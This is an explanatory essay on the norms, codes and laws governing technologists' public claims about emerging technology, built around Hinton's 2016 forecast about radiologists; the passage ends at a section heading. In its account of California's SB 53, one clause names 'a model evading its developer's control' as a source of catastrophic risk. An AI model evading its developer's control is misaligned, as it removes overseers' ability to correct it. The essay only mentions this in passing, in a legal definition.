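# Technologists' responsibility for public discourse: norms for making claims about emerging technology

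## Who speaks for a new technology, and what the terms mean

The people who build or study a new technology usually also explain it to the public. They announce results, predict what comes next, and advise governments, firms and families on how to respond. Norms for such statements come from professional codes, law, research ethics and a long debate among scientists about what they owe the public. These norms apply mainly to technologists, meaning researchers, engineers and executives whose public authority rests on technical work.

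In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped start the current boom in artificial intelligence (AI), told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, would do better than these doctors at interpreting medical scans. In the version that The New Republic quotes, he added, "It might be 10 years." The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers the remark as extraordinarily confident. Two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton, and neither challenged him.

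Many people had reason to act on that sentence, including hospitals planning training places years ahead, officials funding those places, investors choosing among start-ups, and patients wondering who will read their scans. Most of the evidence concerns medical students. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a survey of students at 32 American medical schools found that AI had dissuaded one-sixth of those who would otherwise have put radiology first. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* covers 101 students in São Paulo in their fourth to sixth years. Of the 26 who had at some point considered radiology, 18 had since given up the idea, 11 of them because of AI. A newer Canadian survey suggests a milder effect. RT Medical, a company blog, reports that only 2.5% of 401 students and residents called AI "extremely influential" in their choice, while 57%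 put its influence at slight or moderate.

These surveys cannot separate the effect of Hinton's remark from that of everything else students heard about AI in those years. But a young doctor who was in college in 2016 calls his words "consequential" in The New Republic, and recalls a stream of articles in the late 2010s announcing the end of radiology. The field survived, and the radiology staff of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction* in Radiology Business. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

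Claims of this sort carry more weight than most opinions, partly because the audience cannot check them. In 2016, neither a student nor the dean of a medical school could test a neural network against a hospital's radiologists, so they had to judge the speaker instead of the claim. Even Hinton could only extrapolate, because the technology was unfinished. Such a forecast can also change the outcome it describes. If enough students had believed him, there would have been a shortage of radiologists regardless of how well the machines worked.

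Speakers may also have a stake in the technology. Hinton worked at Google when he made the remark, and deep learning was his life's work. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) studied the 100 people whom Time magazine named in 2023 as the most influential in AI. A third held top executive posts and 11% were billionaires. These shares depend heavily on the choice of list. The researchers also considered UNESCO's advisory body on AI, where the shares were 13% and 3%, but chose Time's list partly because it had more wealthy and powerful people. They then compared the 100 with 330 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The public feared AI getting out of control, while the influential figures talked more about regulation and saw more benefits. Moreira and colleagues suspect that the talk of regulation deflects attention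 from profit, but magazine interviews cannot establish that motive.

People seem to trust speakers somewhat less when they have a stake in the subject. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, noted in 2026 that 87% of the British public trust scientists who work for universities, and that scientists in industry and government are trusted less. Much of the most advanced work in AI now happens in companies, so the people who know most about it often belong to the group that the public trusts less.

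### Public intellectuals and thought leaders

The political scientist Daniel Drezner offers the best-known account of how experts of this kind gain an audience. In *The Ideas Industry* (2017), he observes that conferences, lecture series and TED talks have created more demand for ideas than ever, even though people lament the decline of the public intellectual. He explains this by distinguishing two sorts of people who supply ideas. A public intellectual has enough training to comment on a wide range of policy questions and spends much of the time exposing bad ideas. A thought leader is an "intellectual evangelist" who develops one way of explaining the world and then tries to convert everybody to it.

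Joyner (2017), in a review of the book, lists the contrasts Drezner draws between public intellectuals and thought leaders. Drezner calls public intellectuals foxes, who know many things, and thought leaders hedgehogs, who know one big thing. Public intellectuals criticise and doubt, while thought leaders create and believe. Public intellectuals reason deductively, from general principles to the case at hand, and thought leaders reason inductively, from particular experiences to a general lesson.

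Drezner attributes the thought leader's advantage to three trends. Trust in institutions and professions has fallen for half a century, so critics who argue from authority persuade fewer people. American politics has polarised, which gives ideologically pure speakers a separate audience that never hears the other side. He considers the third trend, economic inequality, the most important. Rich people once put their money into universities and foundations; they now set up their own salons and publishing platforms, take a close interest in what comes out of them, and tend to like ideas that suit them. Drezner wants "more discord and more debate", with public intellectuals taking on the popular thought leaders one by one, rather than a return to the old gatekeepers.

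A writer at the Canadian blog In Due Course, who heard Drezner lecture on the book, thinks Drezner underrates a fourth cause, the decline of the mass media. Journalists, like public intellectuals, are sceptical generalists, and they used to call on public intellectuals when they wanted to expose a charlatan. The same writer says that a well-known Canadian author's speakers' bureau, not his publisher, turned down his idea for a book because nobody would want to hear a talk about it.

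Drezner wrote about policy ideas in America, and technologists fit his scheme only in part. Their expertise is real, often greater than that of his public intellectuals, but usually narrow. In 2016 Hinton was a hedgehog in Drezner's sense, because he had one very good idea and applied it to a profession he did not practise. The lecture in Canada included Drezner's "Thanksgiving test" of whom a family at dinner will defer to in an argument. They defer to the doctor on medicine and the lawyer on law, but readily contradict the political scientist. Almost any family would defer to Hinton on neural networks. His claim, however, was about the future of radiology, and neither he nor anyone else on that stage was a radiologist.

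"Thought leader" is an awkward term because it is also marketing jargon. In business it means a person or firm that clients treat as the authority in some field, and one common definition adds that the thought leader profits from the reputation. Companies call their own brochures "thought leadership". The sense worth keeping is Drezner's narrower one, a person who gains influence by promoting an idea, usually a single big one, that others take up.

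### Attitudinal leadership and opinion leadership

Hinton told his listeners that machines would soon outperform radiologists, and his remark also influenced how they felt about the technology. This second effect can be called attitudinal leadership, influence over how others feel about a technology, whether hopeful, afraid or indifferent, as distinct from what they know about it. This is a working definition, as the phrase has no settled one. *Leadership perceptions as attitudes*, which has the nearest usage in management research, instead concerns the attitudes that followers hold towards their leaders.

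People can feel threatened by a technology they know little about. Of the 101 students in São Paulo, 53 saw AI as a threat to the job market in radiology, and 65 said they did not know much about the new AI technologies, so at least 17 must have been in both groups. Whoever or whatever shaped those students' attitude had not taught them much about the subject.

Sociologists have studied this kind of influence since the 1940s under the name of opinion leadership. Paul Lazarsfeld found it while studying how voters in Erie County, Ohio, made up their minds in the 1940 presidential election. The influential people were mostly ordinary acquaintances rather than famous figures. Elihu Katz, who later collaborated with Lazarsfeld, recalled in *His Master’s Voice* (2022) that they seemed to follow political messages in the media more closely than the people they influenced. Lazarsfeld therefore hypothesized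 a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from radio and print to opinion leaders, and from them to less active members of the public. He and Katz then examined the hypothesis among several hundred women in Decatur, Illinois, asking who influenced whom in shopping, fashion, public affairs and the choice of films. Katz reviewed the first decade or so of tests in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and judged that they largely supported the hypothesis and refined it considerably.

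Later work on medicine also emphasizes informal influence. *Is the involvement of opinion leaders in the implementation of research findings a feasible strategy?* defines opinion leadership as the degree to which a person can, fairly often and without formal authority, change other people's attitudes or behaviour in a desired direction. Attitudinal leadership overlaps with the part of this definition about attitudes, but it is broader in that a chief executive or Nobel laureate can exercise it from a stage, over people they have never met. Use of the term "opinion leader" has broadened in the same way. *Mapping Technological Futures* (Skórski, Landowska and Rajda, 2025) applies "key opinion leaders" to 400 prominent voices on X, though their prominence does not establish that they influence public attitudes.

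The older theory still explains part of the radiology case. Few medical students were at the Toronto conference, but the American survey linked lower rankings of radiology to students' exposure to opinions about AI, and Becker's attributes the deterrent to negative opinions within the medical community. This looks like a two-step flow, in which a technologist's claim reaches students through the doctors who teach them. The survey does not show whether the claim spread this way, though, and some of those doctors may have formed their views independently.

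According to *Changing hearts and minds*, Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations spread, saw opinion leaders as similar to village elders, whose guidance people seek when they are unsure whether to adopt something. In his view, opinion leaders help form attitudes more than they change existing ones. If Rogers is right, technologists have the most influence before the public has made up its mind, which is also when there is the least evidence about the technology.

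### From filling a deficit to dialogue

What scientists think they owe the public has changed since the 1980s, and Britain documented the change unusually well. In 1985 a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer wrote the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science*, usually called the Bodmer report. Its "most direct and urgent message" was for scientists to learn to communicate with the public, be willing to do so, and "consider it your duty to do so". Bodmer's group argued that better public understanding of science would make the country richer and improve its decisions, and that publicly funded researchers must account for their work. Later critics called this the deficit model, because it treats the public as lacking knowledge that experts can supply. The label is a little unfair, because Bodmer's group also wanted people to understand risk, uncertainty and the limits of science,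 and did not expect better understanding to produce agreement.

Under the deficit model, an expert's main duty is to be clear. Bodmer's group told scientists to drop their jargon and to expect only a few minutes, or three pages of typescript, to explain even the most complex issue. The group recognised that this is difficult because scientific training pushes people towards "a carefully considered and much qualified statement". Hinton's six words about radiologists were brief, but they contained no qualification.

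By 2000 the mood had changed, after public disputes that included one over genetically modified food. The science and technology committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, diagnosed a "crisis of trust". Patrick Jenkin, who led the inquiry, explained its conclusions in a House of Lords debate (2001). He said that people who reject an expert's assurance often object to the expert reducing a question about values to a scientific one, rather than to science itself. The inquiry therefore called for regulators to work in the open and for dialogue, in which scientists listen as well as inform, to replace one-way instruction. Dialogue requires more than a clear explanation, because a technologist also has to find out what the people affected know and care about, and accept that some will still object however good the explanation is. Hinton, for example, would have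 had to ask radiologists about their daily work before advising anybody to stop training them.

Four decades after Bodmer's report, the Royal Society (2026) credited it with making public engagement a normal concern of scientists. The Society also found that the public want scientists to be open about their work and to discuss its ethical and social implications with them directly. How far scientists have done so is debatable. *Twenty years after influential Lords report*, in Research Professional News, reports that Robert Winston, who chaired the parent committee of the Lords inquiry, said at the inquiry's twentieth anniversary that people still do not trust scientists. The figure of 87% for university scientists is hard to reconcile with this, unless people can trust scientists in general and still doubt them on the issues they care about most.

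### Results, forecasts and advice

A public statement about a technology can report a result, forecast what will happen, and recommend what to do. Speakers often make these claims without distinguishing them, as Hinton did, but each kind needs a different test.

A report of a result describes something that has already happened, such as a system's score on a set of scans. Other experts can check it against the evidence at once, and hype about a result misstates that evidence. Hinton's remark drew on the sound result that deep learning had become strikingly good at recognising images, and Gans still grants that the argument seemed compelling at the time.

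Hinton forecast that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Only later events can settle a forecast, and only if the speaker has fixed a date and an outcome. Hinton roughly fixed the date, but the outcome was vaguer, because "better than radiologists" might refer to reading a particular kind of scan or to the whole job. The Decoder, a news site about AI, argues that he reduced radiology to image analysis. The growth in staff and pay since 2016 is strong evidence against the forecast if it was about the whole job, but much weaker evidence about how well software now reads a given scan.

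Hinton's advice was to stop training radiologists. Gans rightly separates this advice from the prediction, since it could have been bad even if the prediction had come true. The advice also assumed that there were "plenty of radiologists already", a claim about the medical workforce on which a computer scientist has no special authority. It further assumed, though Hinton didn't say so, that stopping too early would do little harm. But if a country closes its training programmes and the software then arrives late, or can do only part of the work, the country cannot produce new radiologists for years. According to The Decoder, the consequences for patients could have been severe, and forecasters who get such things wrong seldom have to answer for it.

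## What professional codes and the law require of public statements

Hinton's advice about radiologists broke no law, and it is hard to name a body that could have disciplined him for it. Professional societies do write codes of ethics for their members, some scientific fields have their own guidelines, and governments prohibit certain false claims, mainly to customers and investors. The codes cover far more of what technologists tell the public than the law does, but the societies have few ways to enforce them.

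### The general codes

Engineering has the strictest wording. The July 2019 revision of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) code requires engineers to "issue public statements only in an objective and truthful manner". Their professional reports, statements and testimony must include all relevant information and bear the date when they were current. Engineers must also avoid statements that omit a material fact. An engineer who announces a system's best test score but leaves out its failures can therefore break the code even if everything in the announcement is true.

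The society has an unusually exact rule about paid statements. Engineers may not issue technical statements, criticisms or arguments that are "inspired or paid for by interested parties" unless they first name those parties and reveal any interest of their own. The rule applies to critics as much as to promoters. An engineer paid by an AI company to write against a new regulation, or by a rival to write in favour of it, would have to say so at the top of the article.

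The duty to include every relevant fact can conflict with the duty to keep an employer's secrets. The NSPE code forbids engineers to reveal information without the consent of the client or employer, except where the law or the code authorises or requires it. If someone endangers life or property by overruling an engineer's judgment, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". This duty does not amount to permission to alert the press.

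IEEE, an international society for electrical and electronics engineers, has wording better suited to unfinished technology. Its members agree "to be honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data". The word "estimates" covers at least forecasts based on data, and "realistic" sets a higher standard than honesty, since a sincere enthusiast can be unrealistic. Members also agree to improve society's understanding of the capabilities and implications of emerging technologies, to correct their own errors, and to disclose unavoidable conflicts of interest.

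The Association for Computing Machinery's code for computer scientists (ACM, 2018) requires them to disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties", but it is unclear whether these include the public. The code does list the public among those to whom professionals owe "objective, credible evaluations". It also calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. Professionals must report signs of danger, but should first assess the situation carefully, because "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful".

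ACM also wants computing professionals to "respectfully address inaccurate or misleading information related to computing". It adopted this code two years after the Toronto conference, but by that standard, Sutton and Bengio should have spoken up on stage if they thought Hinton was wrong. The code places a heavier responsibility on leaders and counts informal influence over others as leadership, so a famous researcher with no managerial post could easily qualify.

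The main text for researchers in every field is the World Conferences on Research Integrity's *Singapore statement*. It was released in September 2010 after its drafters consulted 350 delegates from 50 countries, according to Times Higher Education's *Don't let views cloud scientific integrity* (2010). Under the statement, researchers who publicly discuss the use and importance of research should "limit professional comments to their recognized expertise" and "clearly distinguish professional comments from opinions based on personal views". They should also disclose conflicts of interest in public communications, as they would in a paper. Times Higher Education took the rule on expertise to mean that researchers who recommend a policy should make clear that they are going beyond their professional knowledge.

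Hinton could meet this standard when he described what neural networks do with images. He would also have been free to give advice on the training of doctors, but he would have had to label it as a personal view.

"Recognised expertise" is harder to apply when the technology is new. Computer scientists know the software, radiologists know the job, and economists know something about how employers respond to machines, but nobody has recognised expertise in all of it. A strict reading of the rule would leave no one to answer the question the public most wants answered. The rule works better if it requires speakers to say which part of their answer rests on their own field.

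### Rules written for one technology

Words such as "objective" and "realistic" leave a lot to the speaker's judgment. Stem cell scientists have tried to be more specific because exaggeration in their field harms identifiable people. Stem cells can develop into specialised tissue, and some companies exploit the hopes this raises by selling unproven treatments.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) issued guidelines in 2016 that made balanced public communication a duty. *Confronting stem cell hype* (Caulfield, Sipp and colleagues, 2016) describes this as "placing a clear obligation on researchers" and notes that earlier versions had no such focus. The paper uses "hype" to mean exaggerating how far the science has progressed, how certain the laboratory results are, or what the research might be used for. Charles Murry, a co-author of the paper, explains in Progress Educational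 Trust's *Stem cell scientists issue new guidelines to cover embryo editing* that the ISSCR is using the guidelines to ask researchers to "take it down a notch".

The 2016 text called for "accurate, balanced" representations and for scientists to approve material about their findings before its release, as BioCentury's *Group warns researchers not to overhype stem cells* reported. The society revised the guidelines in 2021, and the wording is now "accurate, current, balanced, and responsive". An August 2025 update changed only the rules on embryo models made from stem cells (ISSCR, 2025).

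ISSCR's *4. Communications* (2025) contains several rules that an outsider could check:

- Before a clinical trial begins, researchers name the main outcome by which they will judge it. When they announce the results, they should state that outcome and whether the trial achieved it with statistical significance. They should not direct attention to a lesser finding that happened to turn out well. The rule extends to press releases for investors.
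- Researchers should not call a treatment "curative" without evidence of complete or permanent relief. To claim a cure, they need long-term studies in which treated patients die at about the same yearly rate as people of the same age and sex who never had the disease.
- Anyone who posts a paper online before other scientists have reviewed it should tell readers that it is preliminary.
- Researchers should avoid any suggestion that brain organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown in a dish, have human consciousness or self-awareness, and should contradict such claims when others make them.

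The rule on forecasts is looser. Predictions about when a treatment will reach patients, whether regulators will approve it, or what an unrealised technology will be worth must be "accurate, circumspect, and restrained". Nobody can tell whether a forecast is accurate when it is made, so in practice it has to be judged on whether it is circumspect and restrained. ISSCR also warns against understating benefits and risks, so excessive caution is a fault too.

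Mathematicians produced a comparable document for AI in June 2026. It grew out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University, where about 60 people from 10 countries discussed the mechanisation of mathematical research. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello et al., 2026) states that mathematicians have a responsibility "to engage in public discourse to explain and contextualize" methods and results that involve AI. The duty is strongest in a mathematician's own subfield, where only specialists can judge the "depth, difficulty, and significance" of a result.

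This stems from a complaint that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, without a paper, before other mathematicians can evaluate them. The companies then use specific mathematical tasks to advertise their products' general reasoning ability. Alper and colleagues want results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed publications, and under the heading "Don't believe the hype" they advise policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians. Whether AI companies have overstated their mathematical results is a separate dispute. Consulting experts is sound advice either way, because they can also confirm astonishing claims that are true.

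Under the declaration, mathematicians must disclose the AI tools they use in research, but no clause requires those who comment in public to disclose their own interests. Some work with AI companies. Others fear for their funding, their students' careers or the independence of the subject, as the declaration makes clear. An official who consults a mathematician needs to know about both kinds of interest, so NSPE's rule would be worth adopting here.

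All these documents require some form of honesty. They differ more on whether an expert may stay silent and on what happens to someone who breaks the rules.

| Code | Truthfulness | Competence | Disclosure of interests | Duty to inform | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | "Objective and truthful", with no material omissions | Technical opinions need knowledge of the facts and competence | Name the interested party first | Encouraged | State boards discipline licensed engineers under their own rules |
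| IEEE | "Honest and realistic" claims and estimates | Be qualified for a task, or disclose limits | Disclose to affected parties | Yes | IEEE, against members |
| ACM | No deliberately misleading claims; objective evaluations | Mainly concerns work assignments | Be open about real or perceived conflicts | Yes, as context and ability allow | ACM, against members |
| Singapore statement | Report findings fully and objectively | Keep professional comment within recognised expertise | Disclose in public communications | No general duty | Institutions, journals and funders, by their own procedures |
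| ISSCR | Neither overstate nor understate | Seek independent comment in sensitive cases | No rule in the communications section | Encouraged | No penalties in the communications section |
| Leiden Declaration | Human authors answer for correctness | Speak above all on one's own subfield | Disclose AI tools; no rule on personal interests | Yes | Nobody; signing is voluntary |

### Vague wording and weak enforcement

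Critics can fairly object that such codes are too vague to guide anyone and that societies rarely enforce them. Professions can reduce the vagueness by defining words that their members are tempted to misuse, as ISSCR did with "cure". NSPE has a board that publishes opinions on how its code applies. These opinions, collected in *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, work somewhat like case law, though NSPE warns that they are not legal advice. Societies also revise their rules as technology changes. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) overhauled its code in April 2026, partly because of the rise of AI.

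Enforcement is the weaker point. According to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*, the society can respond to a breach with anything from education to expulsion. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension, but it was for breaching the code's rule against harassment (item eight), which is unrelated to technical claims. In Britain, the Institution of Engineering and Technology expelled a member in October 2024. Its *Disciplinary Panel Decisions* gives no reason, so other engineers can't learn from the case what the limits are. Some societies have only recently set up procedures for enforcement. The American Physical Society's board approved a framework for complaints and investigations in October 2024, according to the society's *Ethics Report 2024*.

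Medicine has a clearer precedent for disciplining experts over what they say. The American Association of Neurological Surgeons suspended a member, Donald Austin, for six months over his testimony against another surgeon in a malpractice case. Austin had told the court that most neurosurgeons would share his view that the surgeon had been careless, and the association found that he had no adequate basis for this claim. He sued, and a federal appeals court sided with the association in *Austin v. American Association of Neurological Surgeons* (2001). So a professional body can punish an expert for misrepresenting opinion in a field, at least when the statement is specific and somebody complains.

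A professional society can also support a member who raises an alarm. *IEEE’s Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*, a first-hand account on the engineering history site ETHW, describes how IEEE's board voted to back Salvador Castro in a court case about a defect in equipment for infants with breathing problems. It also describes a restriction that kept IEEE's ethics committee from advising members at all. A volunteer named Elden discovered the restriction in 2015 and spent two and a half years campaigning against it. The restriction was strange, because an engineer deciding whether to go public needs advice beforehand far more than a disciplinary hearing afterwards.

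Bodies that enforce competence rules more strictly can also use them to silence outsiders. Oregon's engineering board fined Mats Järlström $500 after he publicly criticised the timing of yellow traffic lights and described himself as an engineer. He had an engineering degree but no Oregon licence. In 2018 a federal court ruled that the state's restriction on the title "engineer" violated his freedom of speech. His criticism was also correct, and the Institute of Transportation Engineers later revised its guidance along the lines he had proposed.

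The usual rewards of a scientific career also work against professional codes. Trinh and Turner (2025), in *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole*, point out that universities promote researchers for winning grants and publishing in prestigious journals, and that some medical researchers have to raise part or all of their own salaries. Promotional language helps researchers win grants and get published, while an honest timetable or a negative result earns little credit. Trinh and Turner value the ISSCR guidelines but think the guidelines will achieve little unless employers start rewarding accuracy and public engagement. They don't test that remedy, but their diagnosis is persuasive and probably applies even more to a start-up that must raise money every year or two.

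The largest gap in professional codes is that they bind only licensed engineers and members of professional societies. A chief executive need not be either, and a researcher expelled from ACM can keep building AI systems.

### What the law forbids

American law binds companies and executives whether or not they have joined a profession, but it covers fewer kinds of statement. The Federal Trade Commission, the main agency for consumers, described to the Senate its "broad mandate to protect Americans from unfair or deceptive acts or practices" (FTC, 2026). Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove intent to deceive. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, even if the claim turns out to be true.

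The FTC did not need a special law on AI to apply these rules. In September 2024 it announced a $193,000 settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's complaint, the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC continued to bring such cases after the change of president. In April 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general-purpose content. Workado accepted an order that bars such claims without reliable evidence.

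The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) similarly protects investors from false claims about the use of AI, known as "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in machine learning when it did not. In a more serious case in April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. Prosecutors alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas completed them by hand.

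Each of these cases concerned claims about what a product could do or how it worked at the time. Vaguer praise is usually safe, because courts treat it as puffery, meaning talk so general or inflated that no reasonable person would rely on it. In August 2024, a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by investors in the cryptocurrency dogecoin over Elon Musk's statements, including that it was the future currency of Earth. The judge considered these statements aspirational puffery. The doctrine is awkward for public discourse because it makes grand, untestable claims less legally risky than modest, testable ones.

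The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts further protection. Investors who sue a listed company over a forward-looking statement generally lose if the company identified it as such and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. The protection does not cover initial public offerings, claims about present facts, or cases that the SEC brings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a company's share registration documents is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the opinion's basis.

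If a listed company had told its shareholders in 2016 that its software would outperform radiologists within five years, and had attached suitable warnings, it would have had a strong defence against a private lawsuit. It would have needed test results to claim that the software already did so. Hinton was speaking at a conference and was not selling anything, so neither agency had an obvious reason to take an interest.

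California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, goes further by regulating statements about danger. Since January 2026, it has prohibited developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and if it arises from one of several listed causes, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate whether they are following their published safety framework.

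As worded, the ban covers exaggerated claims of danger as well as false reassurance, so it could in principle apply to a company that used warnings as a sales tactic. Such a case would be difficult to win, because the law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies to the larger developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of them.

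Federal investigators are increasingly examining what AI companies tell the public. An earlier FTC demand to OpenAI covered all advertisements or public statements about the capabilities and accuracy of its products, and its disclosures about their risks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. A demand that broad may make an executive's podcast remarks evidence, along with the company's advertising. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News (October 2026), *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (October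 2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information but does not mean the agency has found a violation.

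## Deciding whether to speak, and in what role

Under codes such as IEEE's, technologists should help the public understand new technology, but each must still decide when to speak, which questions to address, and whether to make recommendations as well as explain.

### Reasons to speak and reasons to hold back

The usual argument for a duty to speak starts from the fact that people who build a system can learn of a danger long before regulators or journalists do. *To Post or Not to Post*, an essay in Communications of the ACM about ethicists who study the social network X, sets out one version, in which experts' training gives them the capacity to act, their research shows them the harm, and together these can create a duty to seek change. The essay separates duties, which usually come with a job or office, from obligations, which bind people only once they accept that they owe someone something.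 The two can conflict, as when an engineer has a duty of confidentiality to a company but feels an obligation to the people its product could hurt.

Technologists who helped create a risk have a further reason to speak about it. The essay cites Arne Næss, a Norwegian environmental philosopher, who held researchers in both industry and universities responsible for how their employers use their results. Many of the physicists who campaigned for control of atomic weapons after 1945 had worked on the bomb.

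Insiders have more urgent reason to speak when others stay silent. Anja Kaspersen and Kobi Leins write in Carnegie Council's *Who Decides Who Decides What Conversations Are Allowed About Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that many people in AI voiced unease to them privately but would not do so publicly, for fear of losing their influence or their jobs. They compare this with banking before the 2008 crash, when uneasy bankers sent anonymous emails to the journalist Gillian Tett's team. The fear has some basis. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

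*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* surveyed 71,922 people and found that in most countries, most people want scientists to engage more in society and policymaking.

But experts may know too little about the question, and by speaking they may lose the reputation for neutrality that made people listen. People disagree about whether experts should stay neutral. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) cites 15 focus groups in Denmark, where citizens, journalists and scientists largely wanted neutral communication rather than political prescriptions. It also cites an American survey in which 51% agreed that scientists should take an active part in policy debates. Agreement was 67% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans.

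Experts can also crowd out other people. A parliamentary committee hears a limited number of witnesses, and an engineer may take the place of a radiologist or a patient. This matters more if engineers see the technology differently from the people they displace. Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed AI researchers in the United States and found that they perceived about as much risk as the public did, but more benefit. Those who read social science research on AI were more inclined to give citizens, users and civic groups a say in regulation. This is only a correlation, and researchers who already hold inclusive views may be more likely to seek out such reading.

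The duty to speak is strongest when an insider is the only person who can report a fact, such as a dangerous fault in a product. Technologists have the most reason to hold back from advising other people on how to run their hospitals or schools, because they know less about those and plenty of better-informed people can speak.

### Speaking outside one's field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne used the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical studies found no such benefits. Vitamin C manufacturers paid for his campaign and made fortunes.

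Ballantyne worries more about less obvious cases. He calls a question "hybridized" if a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field, and an expert in just one of those fields can trespass without noticing. He considers three defences that a trespasser might offer, and thinks each rarely works:

- The other field has nothing relevant to add. A trespasser usually has to know that field well before dismissing it.
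- The trespasser's own evidence settles the question. If so, it is odd that experts are still arguing about it.
- The trespasser's skills carry over. Psychologists have found that such transfer often fails, and that people can believe they have managed it when they haven't.

Trespassers should therefore either learn the other field or stop giving confident answers to questions that depend on it. Ballantyne does not object to their investigating such questions. He also allows them a useful hedge: they can make a conditional claim, such as "if the other field shows X, then Y follows."

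Suppose a radio presenter asks a machine-learning engineer who builds translation software whether AI will cause mass unemployment. She can say what kinds of text the software handles, how often it makes mistakes, what it costs to run and how fast it has improved. If her tests show that translators who use it take half as long per page, she can report that too, as long as she says which texts and translators she tested.

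The number of translators needed equals the number of pages, times the hours per page, divided by the hours each translator works. Her tests measured only the hours per page, so they don't show that half of all translators will lose their jobs. In a market with 100 translators, halving the hours per page leaves work for 50 if customers order as many pages as before. If translation becomes cheaper and they order 50% more pages, there is work for 75, and if they order two and a half times as many as before, there is work for 125.

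A labour economist would try to estimate how demand responds to price and how much of the saving employers would pass on to customers. They would also study whether displaced translators find other jobs, and at what wage, because national unemployment depends on that. Radiology shows how far technical progress and employment can diverge. But the economist cannot answer the presenter's question alone either, because the answer also depends on how good the software will be in five years, which the engineer knows more about.

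The engineer could reply, "In our tests, the software halved the time a translator spends on a page. If demand stays the same, we'll need fewer translators. I don't know whether it will. That's a question for a labour economist." If the presenter presses her for a number, she can offer a guess, but she should call it a guess in the same sentence, because an editor may cut the next one.

Mikkel Gerken, another philosopher, has proposed a rule for experts who speak outside their field. If listeners are likely, or entitled, to take what they say as expert testimony, the experts should add that it is not. So the duty depends on the audience. Hinton needed a disclaimer when he spoke on a stage in Toronto, but an engineer who speculates about jobs over lunch with colleagues does not.

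*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) argues that a disclaimer is too weak for a court, and that expert witnesses should make no claims outside their area that would normally require an expert. Satta describes the case of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat on a guard and was convicted of attempted murder. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but two of the prosecution's experts, a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, testified that it could. An appeals court upheld the verdict because the jury had chosen to believe the witnesses who said so. Satta's stricter rule would also suit legislative hearings, where politicians may act on an answer and forget the disclaimer.

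Some writers think the warnings against trespassing go too far. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, though they also need to know whom to defer to, and how. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, asks who gets to draw the boundaries, since a field can claim a question it has no special ability to answer. The objection is fair, because radiologists, for example, aren't the only people qualified to judge the future of radiology, and they have a stake in it. A disclaimer addresses this better than silence because it lets the outsider make the argument.

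### Four roles for an expert

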